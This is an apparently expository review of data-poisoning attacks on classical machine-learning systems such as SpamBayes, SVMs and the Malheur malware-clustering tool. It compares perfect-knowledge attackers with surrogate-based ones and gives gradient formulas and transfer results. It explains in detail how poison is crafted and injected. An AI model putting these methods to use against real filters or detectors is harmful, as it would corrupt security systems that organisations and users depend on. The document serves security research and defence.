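# Poisoning attacks with imperfect knowledge: can a surrogate model stand in for a target the attacker cannot see?

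## How poisoning works and what an attacker may know

A poisoning attack corrupts a machine-learning system by tampering with the data it learns from. Many systems learn from data that strangers supply. Spam filters, for example, learn from incoming mail and malware detectors from uploaded files, so anyone who can send mail or upload files can slightly influence those systems. How much harm an attacker can do depends on what they know. Much of the early research assumed an attacker who knew everything about the *target*, the system under attack. It also suggested that an attacker who knew less could build a *surrogate*, a stand-in that learns from similar data, and prepare the poison against that. The attack *transfers* if the poison that works on the surrogate also works on the target, which it may not.

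### A spam filter and a malware-grouping tool

A classifier takes an input and returns a label, such as "spam" or "legitimate". It uses measured properties of the input, called features, which for an email may be the words it contains. A learning algorithm sets the classifier's internal numbers, called parameters, by fitting them to a training set of examples whose labels are known.

In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes gives every word $w$ a spam score:

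$$\text{score}(w)=\frac{s_w}{s_w+h_w}$$

Here $s_w$ is the share of spam messages in the training set that contain the word, and $h_w$ is the same share for legitimate messages. The filter moves the scores of rarely seen words towards a default value, then combines the most informative scores into a message score between 0 and 1. By default, it labels a message legitimate if this score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

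An organisation may retrain such a filter regularly, perhaps weekly, on the mail it has received to keep up with new spam. The attacker therefore sends spam stuffed with ordinary words. The organisation correctly labels these messages as spam, and the filter learns to associate the ordinary words with spam. Suppose the training set holds 5,000 messages of each kind, and a word occurs in 20 legitimate messages and 2 spam ones. Its raw score is 0.09. If the attacker adds 100 messages containing the word, the score rises to 0.83, and future legitimate mail that uses the word looks suspicious.

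With 101 attack messages in a training set of 10,000, the filter's accuracy fell so far that Nelson and colleagues judged most users would gain nothing from keeping it. The 1% figure somewhat understates the amount of poison, because each message contained a whole dictionary. At 2% of the messages, the poison contained between six and seven times as many words as all the original mail.

Unlike classification, clustering needs no labels, because the algorithm groups items by similarity. Security analysts use it to sort the many new malicious programs into families, reasoning that disguised variants of one program still behave much the same when they run. Malheur, an open-source tool, groups programs by the behaviour recorded in a monitored test environment. In *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering*, Biggio, Rieck and colleagues (2014) attacked Malheur by adding extra actions to malware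 samples while leaving their malicious functions intact. Poison amounting to 3% of the samples could wreck the grouping, though the attacker in that experiment knew everything about the system. Getting such samples in need not be hard, since anyone can submit files to public analysis services from which analysts collect malware.

Attacks like this have happened outside the laboratory. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), lists several campaigns in which attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and an incident in which someone submitted near-identical ransomware samples to the VirusTotal service so that it would misclassify that ransomware family. Both systems kept updating on newly received data.

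### What poisoning is, and what attackers want from it

A poisoning attack corrupts the data a model learns from, whereas an evasion attack alters an input at test time so that an already trained model misclassifies it. A spammer who misspells "lottery" to get past a filter is evading it, while one who sends emails full of ordinary words, so that the filter learns to associate those words with spam, is poisoning it. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) describes evasion as pushing an input across the boundary that a classifier draws between its classes, and poisoning as moving that boundary. Poisoning can therefore affect inputs that the attacker cannot edit. For example, someone who wants a malware detector to block a competitor's harmless app cannot rewrite the app, but may be able to contribute training samples.

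The distinction between training-time and test-time attacks largely disappears for clustering. Biggio, Pillai and colleagues (2013) observed in *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* that clustering has no separate test phase, so an attacker who wants to change the result must tamper with the data to be clustered.

Attackers also differ in what they want. In an availability attack, the attacker tries to lower a system's overall accuracy until the system is useless. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to change the output only on a few chosen inputs. A backdoor makes the model misbehave whenever its input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, so the attacker must influence both the training data and the later input. Labels for these attacks vary in the literature. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues,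 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, calls availability attacks "indiscriminate" and classes the other two as integrity violations.

The dictionary attack on SpamBayes is an availability attack. Nelson and colleagues also tried a targeted attack, in which the attacker wants to stop one email, such as a rival's bid for a contract. The attacker fills the attack messages with words that the email is likely to contain. When the attacker guessed 30% of the email's words, 300 attack messages sent to an inbox of 5,000 changed the label on 60% of the chosen emails.

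An availability attack has to change predictions broadly, which anyone monitoring the system's accuracy will usually notice, whereas a targeted attack has to move the decision boundary in only one place. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, therefore regard transferable availability poison as much harder to make than poison with a narrower goal.

### Optimised poison as a two-level problem

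A dictionary is crude poison. A more calculating attacker searches for the training examples that would do the most harm. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, carried out such a search against the support vector machine, or SVM, a standard classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as it can. In the notation of Demontis and colleagues, lightly simplified, the attacker's problem is

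$$\max_{x'}\; L(D_{\text{val}},\,w^\star)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w^\star\in\arg\min_{w}\;\mathcal{L}\big(D_{\text{tr}}\cup\{(x',y)\},\,w\big)$$

The right-hand part describes ordinary training. $D_{\text{tr}}$ is the clean training data, and $(x',y)$ is the poison point, with features $x'$ and label $y$. Any setting of the model's parameters is written $w$. Training minimises $\mathcal{L}$, which is typically the error on the training data plus a penalty that discourages overfitting. The setting that makes $\mathcal{L}$ smallest is $w^\star$, which gives the parameters of the model trained on the clean data plus the poison.

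The left-hand part describes the attack. The attacker picks the $x'$ that maximises $L$, the finished model's error, or loss, on a separate validation set of clean examples, $D_{\text{val}}$. The label $y$ stays fixed during the search, and an attacker with several poison points can optimise them one after another.

The poison point $x'$ affects the validation loss $L(D_{\text{val}},w^\star)$ only through the trained parameters $w^\star$. To decide whether a small change to $x'$ is an improvement, the attacker has to work out how training would shift the parameters and how that shift would change the model's errors. For some algorithms, including the SVM, the attacker can predict this with calculus. The condition on $w^\star$ uses $\in$ rather than $=$ because training may have several equally good solutions, in which case the attacker also needs to know which one the learner will reach.

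In experiments on distinguishing pairs of handwritten digits, Biggio and colleagues raised an SVM's error rate from 2–5% to 15–20% by adding a single optimised point to 100 training images. Their attacker knew the training data, which they called a generally unrealistic assumption.

The same scheme covers the other aims with a different outer objective. For a targeted attack, the attacker assigns the desired wrong labels to the chosen examples and minimises the loss on those labels, while keeping the loss on ordinary examples low. For a backdoor attack, the chosen examples carry the trigger. In clustering, the inner step runs the clustering algorithm on the contaminated data, and the outer objective is the distance between the groupings of the original items before and after poisoning. One option is to count the pairs of items that share a group in one result but not in the other.

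Solving the problem exactly takes a lot of computation. According to Cinà and colleagues, the standard gradient-based method needs computing time that grows with the cube of the number of parameters and memory that grows with the square, so it cannot be used for networks with millions of parameters. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that many attackers in the literature have therefore turned to shortcuts. The formulation is still in use, however. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) treats poisoning as a two-level game between an attacker and a learner.

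### Four things an attacker may know

The attacker may or may not know each part of the inner problem. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) divides this knowledge into four components: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm (with the objective it minimises) and the trained parameters.

| Component | In the spam filter | In the malware-grouping tool | What an attacker can use in its place |
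|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The organisation's past mail | The collected malware samples | Data from a similar source |
| Features | The words that the filter counts | The recorded behaviours and their encoding | A partial or guessed set of features |
| Algorithm | The word-scoring rule | The grouping method and its rule for forming the final groups | Another algorithm for the same task |
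| Parameters | The word scores after training | The user's configuration settings | Values from training or tuning on the substitute data |

An attacker with perfect knowledge knows the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and its parameters. This worst case is usually studied because it gives an upper bound on the damage a system may suffer. Anything less is limited knowledge, and Muñoz-González and colleagues single out two common cases. In one, the attacker knows the features and the algorithm but needs surrogate data. In the other, the attacker knows the data, perhaps because the target learns from a public dataset, but needs a surrogate algorithm. An attacker who lacks the training data must also estimate the parameters, which depend on it.

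Which component stays secret varies with the system. Malheur's source code is public, so anyone can see which features it uses. Suciu and colleagues point out that companies selling malware detection hide their features more often than their algorithms. Such a detector may have a public architecture but use private data and undisclosed features, such as a program's reputation score. Cinà and colleagues also include the test inputs among the things an attacker may know. Some targeted attacks are optimised for one exact image and may fail on another photograph of the same object.

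Security researchers often describe an attacker's knowledge with three labels: "white-box" for full knowledge, "black-box" for little or none, and "grey-box" for the range between. These labels leave out detail. For example, Demontis and colleagues call their attacker black-box, even though the attacker knows the features and can sample data like the target's.

An attacker who knows none of the four components may still have query access, the ability to submit inputs to the target and see its outputs, through a public interface. NIST classes such an attacker as black-box, whereas Demontis and colleagues use the term for an attacker without query access. Queries are very useful for evasion because the attacker can try an altered input, see the output and adjust the input; recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. They help less directly with poisoning. The attacker can learn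 how the current model behaves and use its outputs to label surrogate data, but cannot see the effect of a new poison point until the target has trained on it. If the target is a filter that retrains weekly, the attacker gets one trial a week. Most black-box poisoning in the literature has relied on surrogates, according to Cinà and colleagues.

### The outline of a surrogate attack

In general terms the attack has five steps, and it can fail at any of them.

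1. The attacker collects data like the target's training data, ideally from the same source. A small or skewed sample leaves gaps. Poison that exploits a gap in the surrogate dataset may do nothing to a target whose own data fill it, and the attacker will then overestimate the damage.
2. They train a surrogate model on that data. With the wrong algorithm, or with some features missing, the surrogate may draw its boundary in a different place from the target.
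3. They solve the two-level problem, or some cheaper version of it, against the surrogate. The search can settle on a quirk of that one model, which Demontis and colleagues consider likelier when the surrogate is complex and its loss changes erratically with the training sample. There is also a practical obstacle, since the solution is a list of feature values and the attacker still needs a real email or a working program that has them.
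4. They get the poison into the target's training data. Usually they control only a small fraction of it, other people may decide the labels, and a defender may discard examples that look unlike the rest.
5. The defender trains the target, and the attacker hopes for transfer.

Poisoning differs from evasion in the last step. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) describes the standard surrogate-based evasion attack as a single-level problem, in which the attacker looks for the small change to an input that maximises the loss of a surrogate with fixed parameters. The target's parameters are also already fixed, though the attacker does not know them, and the attack works if the surrogate and the target respond alike to a single altered input.

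A poisoner has to predict how a model will behave before it has been trained. The defender trains it after the attacker has acted, on data that may have grown or changed, with settings the defender can revise and, for neural networks, usually from a random starting point. The surrogate therefore has to change in the same way as the target when poison enters its training data, not just resemble the target as it stands today. Demontis and colleagues accordingly measure transfer differently for the two kinds of attack, using the target's loss on the altered input for evasion and its loss on clean validation data after training with the poison for poisoning.

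## The assumption of perfect knowledge and the proposal to use surrogates

An attacker with perfect knowledge can test the attack beforehand by training a copy of the target on the clean data plus the poison and measuring the damage. Several early papers on poisoning assumed such an attacker. They suggested that a real attacker could collect surrogate data to replace the clean data, but they did not test poison made from surrogate data. An earlier attack, on a spam filter, had needed far less knowledge.

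### A spam attack that needed little knowledge

Cinà and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks to 2006, when security researchers used rules of thumb to mislead particular systems. Two years later, in the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, Nelson and colleagues assumed an attacker who could not forge email headers and might know nothing about the victim's mail except its language.

Nelson and colleagues wrote the attacker's uncertainty into their definition of the best attack email. Let $p$ be the attacker's belief about the next legitimate message $m$, expressed as a probability for each word, and let $I_a(m)$ be the spam score of that message after the filter has trained on attack email $a$. The attacker looks for

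$$\max_{a}\;\mathbb{E}_{m\sim p}\big[I_a(m)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the messages that might come, weighted by how likely the attacker thinks each one is.

For SpamBayes this problem is easy. Adding a word to the attack email raises that word's score without changing the scores of other words, and a higher word score never lowers a message's score, so an extra word can help the attacker but cannot hurt. An attacker who has no idea what the next message will contain should therefore include every word, while one who knows the message needs only the words in it. Nelson and colleagues did not work out the best email of limited length for an attacker with partial knowledge, who might know some of the victim's jargon.

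They compared two substitutes for the victim's vocabulary: the 98,568-word dictionary of the Aspell spell-checker, and the 90,000 most common words in a collection of posts from Usenet, an early internet discussion network. About 61,000 words appeared in both. The Usenet list was shorter but did significantly more damage, because it included slang and common misspellings. When the attack emails made up 1% of the training messages, the Usenet list caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. A simulated attack with an ideal word list soon made the filter label all legitimate mail as spam.

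In the targeted version of the attack, a partial guess of an email's words was often enough, because the words the attacker guessed correctly typically gained a lot of spam score, while the words they missed lost only a little. A well-informed attacker could keep 90% of the chosen emails out of the inbox.

The attack was easier to catch when the attacker did not know the victim's mail. Nelson and colleagues tried a defence that trains small copies of the filter with and without each new message, then discards any message that makes the copies much worse. In a preliminary trial, it caught every dictionary attack email and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It could not detect the emails from the targeted attack, which affect how the filter classifies one future message and may not visibly change how it classifies mail already in the training set.

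### Optimised poison and the suggestion of surrogate data

The 2012 attack on support vector machines (SVMs) used the target's training data much more directly. An SVM's boundary depends only on the training examples that lie on the edge of the margin or on the wrong side of that edge. To decide which way to move a poison point, Biggio and colleagues used a formula built from the similarities between the examples exactly on the edge. The formula holds only while the same examples stay there, so the attack moved the point in many tiny steps and updated the SVM after each one. An attacker working from a different sample would find different examples on the edge and calculate a different direction. That direction might still be a good one, but the derivation doesn't guarantee it.

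Biggio and colleagues called their assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and added that an attacker could use a surrogate training set drawn from the same distribution. They cited the spam-filter paper as an example, but it fits only loosely, because Usenet posts are not drawn from the same distribution as the victim's email and the dictionary attack did not require calculating a gradient from them.

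Work on clustering made the suggestion more concrete. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues proposed that the attacker collect samples from the same source as the target, such as honeypots, machines that security researchers leave vulnerable so that malware will infect them. For the attack on Malheur a year later, Biggio and colleagues suggested using public malware blacklists as the source. In both papers, they assumed perfect knowledge in all their experiments and left limited knowledge to future work.

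Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, tested surrogates only for evasion. Their targets were SVMs trained on 500 PDF files to recognise malicious ones from counts of certain keywords. The attacker knew the features and the learning algorithm, had 100 other files, and labelled them by querying the target. Files altered to fool a surrogate trained on this small set evaded the target only slightly less often than files altered with perfect knowledge. The results were similar when the attacker used the files' true labels instead of querying.

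For poisoning, Biggio and colleagues went back to assuming perfect knowledge. They remarked that someone attacking a network intrusion detector "may easily sniff network packets" (record passing traffic) and train a surrogate on them, but they left the analysis of this attack to future work as well. The evasion result cannot replace that analysis, because a surrogate for poisoning must also respond to new training data as the target would. Recorded packets also lack the labels in the defender's training set. In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues knew of no earlier study of whether poison made against one learning algorithm works on another.

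### A formula for partial knowledge

Although the clustering experiments assumed perfect knowledge, the 2013 paper had a more general definition of the attacker's problem:

$$\max_{A'\in\Omega(A)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\big[g(A';\theta)\big]$$

The symbol $\theta$ is a complete description of the target: its data, features, algorithm and parameters. The attacker does not know which description is true, so their belief is a probability distribution $\mu$ over the possible ones. They start with a set of samples $A$, which may be empty if the poison only has to spoil the clustering. $\Omega(A)$ is the set of all versions of the poison they can make, and $A'$ is the version they choose. The function $g(A';\theta)$ measures how well that poison would achieve the attacker's goal if $\theta$ were true. The best poison has the highest average $g$ over the descriptions the attacker believes possible.

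The spam-filter formula has the same form but covers less, because Nelson and colleagues' attacker was unsure about the next message, whereas $\mu$ can express doubt about any part of the target. Biggio and colleagues measured this doubt by the entropy of $\mu$, which increases as the attacker spreads their belief more widely.

With perfect knowledge, $\mu$ puts all its weight on the true description $\theta_0$. Its entropy is then zero, and the attacker maximises $g(A';\theta_0)$ rather than an average over possible descriptions.

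An attacker with one surrogate also puts all the weight on a single description, but this description is a guess, $\hat\theta$, and the attacker maximises $g(A';\hat\theta)$. This is the perfect-knowledge problem with different inputs, so the attacker can reuse the same software. But the calculation doesn't account for the attacker's uncertainty about $\hat\theta$, so an attacker who is almost sure of it will make the same poison as one who picked it from a hundred equally plausible candidates.

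The user's settings in Malheur show why this matters. Malheur merges two groups of programs if the gap between them is smaller than a cutoff distance, and the attacker can cause false merges by placing poison in the gaps. Suppose the attacker thinks a high and a low cutoff equally likely and can afford only a fixed number of poison samples. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Plan | False merges if the cutoff is high | False merges if the cutoff is low | Average |
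|---|---|---|---|
| Space the poison widely, to cover more gaps | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Space it closely, to cover fewer gaps | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Close spacing is better on average. But if the attacker builds only one surrogate and happens to give it a high cutoff, wide spacing will look better. They will choose it and expect ten merges, when by their own beliefs they should expect five.

In the real experiments, the attacker knew the cutoff. Biggio and colleagues suggested that a more realistic attacker could estimate it and deliberately err on the low side, which would require more poison. This accounts for the uncertainty by preparing for an unfavourable case rather than by averaging.

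Their own calibration gives some idea of how hard it would be to estimate the cutoff. They set it on a random half of each malware collection and attacked the clustering of the other half. Within each collection, the value hardly changed over five such splits, but it averaged 0.49 for a collection that ended in 2009 and 0.63 for one from 2013. An attacker with a random, correctly labelled sample from the same collection would probably have come close. An attacker who used the 2013 value on the older collection would have set the cutoff too high and might have spaced the poison too widely.

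An attacker can keep some of the uncertainty by building several surrogates, $\hat\theta_1,\dots,\hat\theta_k$, and maximising the average

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} g(A';\hat\theta_i)$$

For evasion, Biggio and colleagues suggested averaging several classifiers to get a better estimate of the target. Doing the same for poisoning takes more computation, because the attacker has to work out how training would change every surrogate each time they adjust the poison. The surrogates also have to differ in whatever the attacker is unsure about. Ten SVMs trained on ten samples of email account for uncertainty about the training data, but not about whether the target is an SVM.

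Later work largely stopped averaging over possible targets. In the framework of Muñoz-González and colleagues, the attacker optimises against one description of the target and estimates whatever is unknown. This is more practical because using the 2013 formula in full requires probabilities for every dataset and algorithm the target might be using, and neither clustering paper explains how an attacker would get them.

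### Does perfect knowledge give a worst case?

The main argument for assuming perfect knowledge is that it gives a limit on the damage. Let $\hat A$ be any poison that an attacker with limited knowledge might choose. As long as $\hat A$ is among the options open to a fully informed attacker,

$$g(\hat A;\theta_0)\;\le\;\max_{A'\in\Omega(A)} g(A';\theta_0)$$

The right-hand side is the most damage any permitted poison can do to the real target, so a defender who can tolerate that much damage does not need to guess what attackers know.

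This is true by definition only if the right-hand side is the real maximum, which the experiments did not find. Biggio and colleagues called their method for SVMs "arguably a crude algorithmic procedure". It stops at a local maximum, where no small change to the poison point increases the damage, although a very different point might. When they used several points, they optimised them one after another rather than together, and the clustering attacks also added one point at a time. On malware data, a search that only estimated each new point's effect eventually did more harm than one that measured it, because the second search passed over points that were useful only in combination with later ones.

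Muñoz-González and colleagues point out that even an attacker who knows the learning algorithm may use a surrogate, because optimising the attack against the real algorithm is too hard.

The clustering results that Biggio and colleagues called an upper bound on the damage are better described as a lower bound on the worst case, because a better search could only have found an attack that did as much damage or more. An attacker with less knowledge can therefore do more damage than they measured, and in later experiments some surrogate attacks did beat perfect-knowledge ones.

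The clustering experiments also unrealistically favored the defender. After each attack, Biggio and colleagues let the algorithm choose the number of groups that brought the result closest to the original, unpoisoned clustering, which a real algorithm would not have for comparison. The attacker's excessive knowledge inflates the measured damage, while the weak search for attack points and the defender's advantage reduce it, so it is hard to say whether a real attack would do more or less damage.

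When the damage is large, such experiments still prove that poison this harmful exists. A small effect is much weaker evidence of safety, because the search may have missed more harmful poison.

### How much the assumption overstates the risk

The objection to assuming perfect knowledge is that few real attackers have it. Biggio and colleagues called the assumption "potentially too pessimistic". It also tends to come with other assumptions that favor the attacker. In the 2012 experiments, the attacker chose the label of each poison point, which is often impossible when a trusted person assigns the labels.

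How much an attacker loses by knowing less depends on the attack. The dictionary attack disabled a spam filter with hardly any information about the victim. But in malware clustering, randomly placed points had no effect on the malware groups because the algorithm put each point in a new group of its own. An experiment that assumes perfect knowledge cannot, on its own, show which case a system resembles.

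Biggio and colleagues proposed using the perfect-knowledge result as a benchmark to see how close a less informed attacker could get. If both attackers use the same search method and the same amount of poison, the gap between their results shows how much the missing knowledge mattered for that attack. This seems the best use of the perfect-knowledge assumption. The comparison does not require a perfect search, although with a weak one the less informed attacker may sometimes do better.

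### Can a defender rely on secrecy?

Biggio and colleagues recommended assuming that the attacker knows at least the algorithm and the features, even when the system is private, because secrets can leak and a system that depends on them may then fail badly. Experience with defences supports this advice. Cinà and colleagues list several that failed once someone designed an attack specifically against them. For instance, attackers have got past filters that remove unusual examples by placing several poison points close together, so that none looks isolated.

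This is a good argument for assuming that the attacker knows the algorithm, the features and any defences. It is weaker for the training data, which Biggio and colleagues admitted would be very difficult to know perfectly in practice. A defender could keep the data secret, as cipher designers publish their method and keep only a key secret, but the data is easier to approximate than a key. A good key is random, so knowing other people's keys is no help in guessing it, whereas one organisation's email has a lot in common with another's. Keeping the data private therefore protects the system only to the extent that poison made with similar data fails against it.

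## Theory of when poison made for one model harms another, and its test

Poison made on a surrogate harms the target if retraining on it causes both models to make similar mistakes. Demontis and colleagues expressed this idea as a formula for the damage and tested it on several kinds of small classifier. They knew of only one earlier test of whether availability poison transfers, a preliminary one by Muñoz-González and colleagues on very simple networks.

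### Differentiating through training

The hard part of improving a poison point $x'$ is predicting how the trained parameters $w^\star$ will shift when it moves. For some learners the attacker can calculate this shift from a property of the finished model. If training has reached a minimum of its objective $\mathcal{L}$, the slope there is zero:

$$\nabla_w \mathcal{L}\big(D_{\text{tr}}\cup\{(x',y)\},\,w^\star\big)=0$$

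This must still hold after $x'$ has moved a little, because the learner would then train to the new minimum. Differentiating with respect to $x'$ gives

$$\nabla_{x'}\nabla_w\mathcal{L}+\Big(\frac{\partial w^\star}{\partial x'}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_w^2\mathcal{L}=0$$

The first term is the slope that moving the point creates directly. The second is the slope that the shift in parameters creates, and the two have to cancel. Solving for the shift, and multiplying by the rate at which the validation loss responds to the parameters, gives the attack gradient:

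$$\nabla_{x'}L=-\big(\nabla_{x'}\nabla_w\mathcal{L}\big)\big(\nabla_w^2\mathcal{L}\big)^{-1}\nabla_w L$$

In an invented example, a learner has one parameter, $w$, and picks the value that minimises half the sum of squared distances to ten numbers, nine clean and one poisoned. That value is their average, so moving the poison by 1 moves $w$ by 0.1. In the formula, the mixed derivative is $-1$ and the second derivative is 10. If the validation loss rises by 3 for each unit of $w$, it rises by 0.3 for each unit of poison. Adding a penalty of $5w^2$ to the training objective pulls $w$ towards zero and raises the second derivative to 20, so the poison moves $w$ only half as far. Penalties of this kind, called regularisation, keep a model from following its training data, including the poison, too closely.

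The attack repeatedly moves the point a step along the gradient, brings any impossible values back into range (such as a pixel darker than black), and retrains the model, stopping when the loss no longer rises. Demontis and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 rounds per point, though about a hundred were usually enough.

### How the surrogate's gradient determines the damage

Write $g$ for the attack gradient of the target and $\hat g$ for that of the surrogate. An attacker with limited knowledge can compute only $\hat g$. Suppose the attacker may move the poison point by a distance of at most $\varepsilon$. For a small step the surrogate's loss is close to a straight line, so the best step against the surrogate goes the full distance in the direction of $\hat g$:

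$$\hat\delta=\varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g}{\lVert\hat g\rVert}$$

The target's loss is also close to a straight line over a short distance, but its slope is $g$. The transfer loss, meaning the target's validation loss after it has trained on the moved point, is therefore about $L+\hat\delta^{\top}g$, where $L$ is its loss with the point in its starting position. The gain from the attack is

$$\Delta L=\varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g^{\top}g}{\lVert\hat g\rVert}\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert$$

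The right-hand side is what an attacker with perfect knowledge would gain by stepping along $g$ itself. Demontis and colleagues identify two quantities in this inequality. The size of the target's gradient, $S=\lVert g\rVert$, determines the most damage a step of a given length can do. The gradient alignment, $R$, is the cosine of the angle between $\hat g$ and $g$, and equals the fraction of that damage the surrogate attack achieves. The surrogate attack's gain is the product of these two quantities and the step length, $\Delta L=\varepsilon S R$.

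Suppose the step length is 0.5 and the surrogate's gradient is $(3,4)$, which has length 5. The attacker moves the point by $(0.3,\,0.4)$. What this does depends on the target:

| Target's gradient | $S$ | $R$ | Gain from the surrogate attack | Gain with perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(4,3)$ | 5 | 0.96 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| $(8,0)$ | 8 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 4 |
| $(4,-3)$ | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

The targets with gradients $(4,3)$ and $(8,0)$ suffer the same damage, although the surrogate is well aligned with the first and poorly aligned with the second. Damage therefore depends on the target's sensitivity as well as on alignment, and a poorly aligned surrogate can harm a sensitive target as much as a well-aligned one harms a less sensitive target. With the gradient $(4,-3)$ the poison has no effect, and if the cosine were negative, it would slightly improve the target.

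The numbers also depend on which changes the attacker may make. If the limit were 0.5 on each feature rather than on the total distance, the best step against the surrogate would be $(0.5,\,0.5)$. That is also a best step against both $(4,3)$ and $(8,0)$, so the attacker would lose nothing by using the surrogate. The surrogate would then only have to get the sign of each feature's effect right.

The third quantity, $V$, does not appear in the formula for the gain. It measures how much the surrogate's loss at the attack point varies when the attacker draws a new training set $D$ from the same distribution and retrains:

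$$V=\mathbb{E}_D\big[L(D_{\text{val}},\hat w)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}_D\big[L(D_{\text{val}},\hat w)\big]^2$$

Here $\hat w$ stands for the surrogate's parameters. $V$ matters because a real attack takes many steps, and if the loss surface changes a lot from one sample to the next, those steps may lead to a peak that exists only for the attacker's own sample.

Regularisation affects both $S$ and $V$. A strong penalty tends to shrink the target's gradient, as in the example of the ten numbers, so poison should harm strongly regularised targets less. It also makes the surrogate's loss less variable, so poison made on strongly regularised surrogates should transfer better. Both comparisons make sense only between models that use the same learning algorithm, whereas $R$ can be used to compare any two surrogates for a given target.

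### Experiments on digits and faces

Demontis and colleagues first tested the theory on handwritten digits, using classifiers trained to tell 8 from 9. Each training set had 500 images. The attacker used 1,000 validation images to compute the poison, and the researchers measured the error on another 1,000. Poison made up as much as 20% of the training data, or 125 added points. They averaged the results over ten random splits.

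They used four algorithms as surrogates. Three produce a straight boundary: the linear SVM, logistic regression, which estimates the probability of each class, and the ridge classifier, which fits the labels by penalised least squares. The fourth, the RBF SVM, can produce a curved one. They trained each with a weak and a strong penalty, which gave eight surrogates, and used the same eight types as targets. They added five targets for which they had no direct attack: two random forests, which take a vote among 100 decision trees, two ordinary neural networks, and a convolutional network, a type designed for images.

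This table gives the test error, in per cent, of seven of the targets at 20% poison:

| Poison made against | Linear SVM, weak penalty | Linear SVM, strong penalty | Logistic, weak | Logistic, strong | RBF SVM, weak | Random forest, unlimited depth | Neural network, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no poison) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| The target itself | 34 | 9 | 31 | 28 | 37 | – | – |
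| Linear SVM, weak | 29 | 6 | 19 | 6 | 15 | 5 | 12 |
| Linear SVM, strong | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Logistic, weak | 33 | 7 | 32 | 8 | 13 | 5 | 9 |
| Logistic, strong | 40 | 26 | 37 | 26 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Ridge, weak | 35 | 14 | 33 | 20 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Ridge, strong | 41 | 23 | 37 | 24 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| RBF SVM, weak | 37 | 5 | 29 | 6 | 42 | 5 | 8 |
| RBF SVM, strong | 15 | 11 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

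Poison made against a surrogate can work. Poison made against logistic or ridge surrogates raised the weakly regularised linear SVM's error from 4% to at least 33%, about as much as the direct attack did. But the attack can fail if the surrogate is poorly chosen. Poison from the strongly regularised logistic surrogate did a lot of harm to linear targets but barely affected the RBF SVM.

The second dataset held photographs of six famous people, and the classifier had to separate the one with the most pictures (530) from the other five (758 together). Training, validation and test sets had 300 images each, again with ten repetitions. This task was harder, and the targets misclassified 13–26% of clean test images. With 20% poison, direct attacks raised the error of most linear targets to around 44%, and several surrogate attacks raised it about as much. Always answering "one of the other five"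 would give an error of about 41%.

### Does the surrogate need the same complexity as the target?

These experiments support using a strongly regularised surrogate for evasion, whatever the target. In an evasion test on the same digits, with the larger of two surrogate datasets and a medium-sized change to the images, inputs altered to fool a strongly regularised linear SVM gave an average error of 69% across the targets, compared with 22% for a weakly regularised one. For poisoning at the 20% level, the weakly regularised surrogate did better, with an average error of 11% compared with 6% for the strongly regularised one.

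Demontis and colleagues concluded that the best surrogate for poisoning is about as complex as the target. They explain that for most classifiers the poisoning loss varies little between training samples, so choosing a surrogate whose loss varies less helps little, and alignment with the target matters more. Surrogates that match the target's level of regularisation tend to be better aligned with it.

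The digit results support this well at low poison levels. With 5% poison, the most harmful surrogate for seven of the eight targets, counting one tie, was the one that shared the target's algorithm and penalty. This comparison mixes similarity in algorithm with similarity in complexity. Holding the surrogate's algorithm fixed and changing only its penalty isolates the effect of complexity. For strongly regularised targets at 20% poison, the strongly regularised version of each surrogate always did at least as much damage as the weakly regularised one, and sometimes far more. For instance, against the strongly regularised linear SVM, poison made with the strongly regularised logistic surrogate caused 26% error, compared with 7% for the weakly regularised version.

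The rule of matching the surrogate's complexity to the target's failed for weakly regularised linear targets at the higher dose. The best surrogates for all three were strongly regularised logistic or ridge models, an exception that Demontis and colleagues acknowledge. The penalties of the two linear SVMs differed by a factor of 10,000, but those of the two ridge classifiers differed only by a factor of ten, which may be why the two ridge surrogates behaved so much alike. On the face data, the difference in average transfer between strongly and weakly regularised surrogates was not statistically significant at 20% poison for any of the four algorithms. Matching complexity is a reasonable first guess for an attacker with a small budget, but I would not rely on it beyond that.

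The predictions about $V$ did worse. On digits, both kinds of SVM transferred *better* when their loss was more variable.

### Random forests and neural networks

No poison raised either random forest's error on the digits above 6%. The neural networks were nearly as hard to harm with poison made on strongly regularised linear surrogates, and their error stayed between 4% and 6%. Demontis and colleagues suggest that these models have enough capacity to memorise odd training examples without changing how they treat the rest. This would fit the poison's appearance, since digits made against strongly regularised surrogates were visibly distorted, while those made against weakly regularised ones had hardly changed. The barely changed digits did more harm to the networks, and those made on the weakly regularised linear SVM raised one network's error to 12%.

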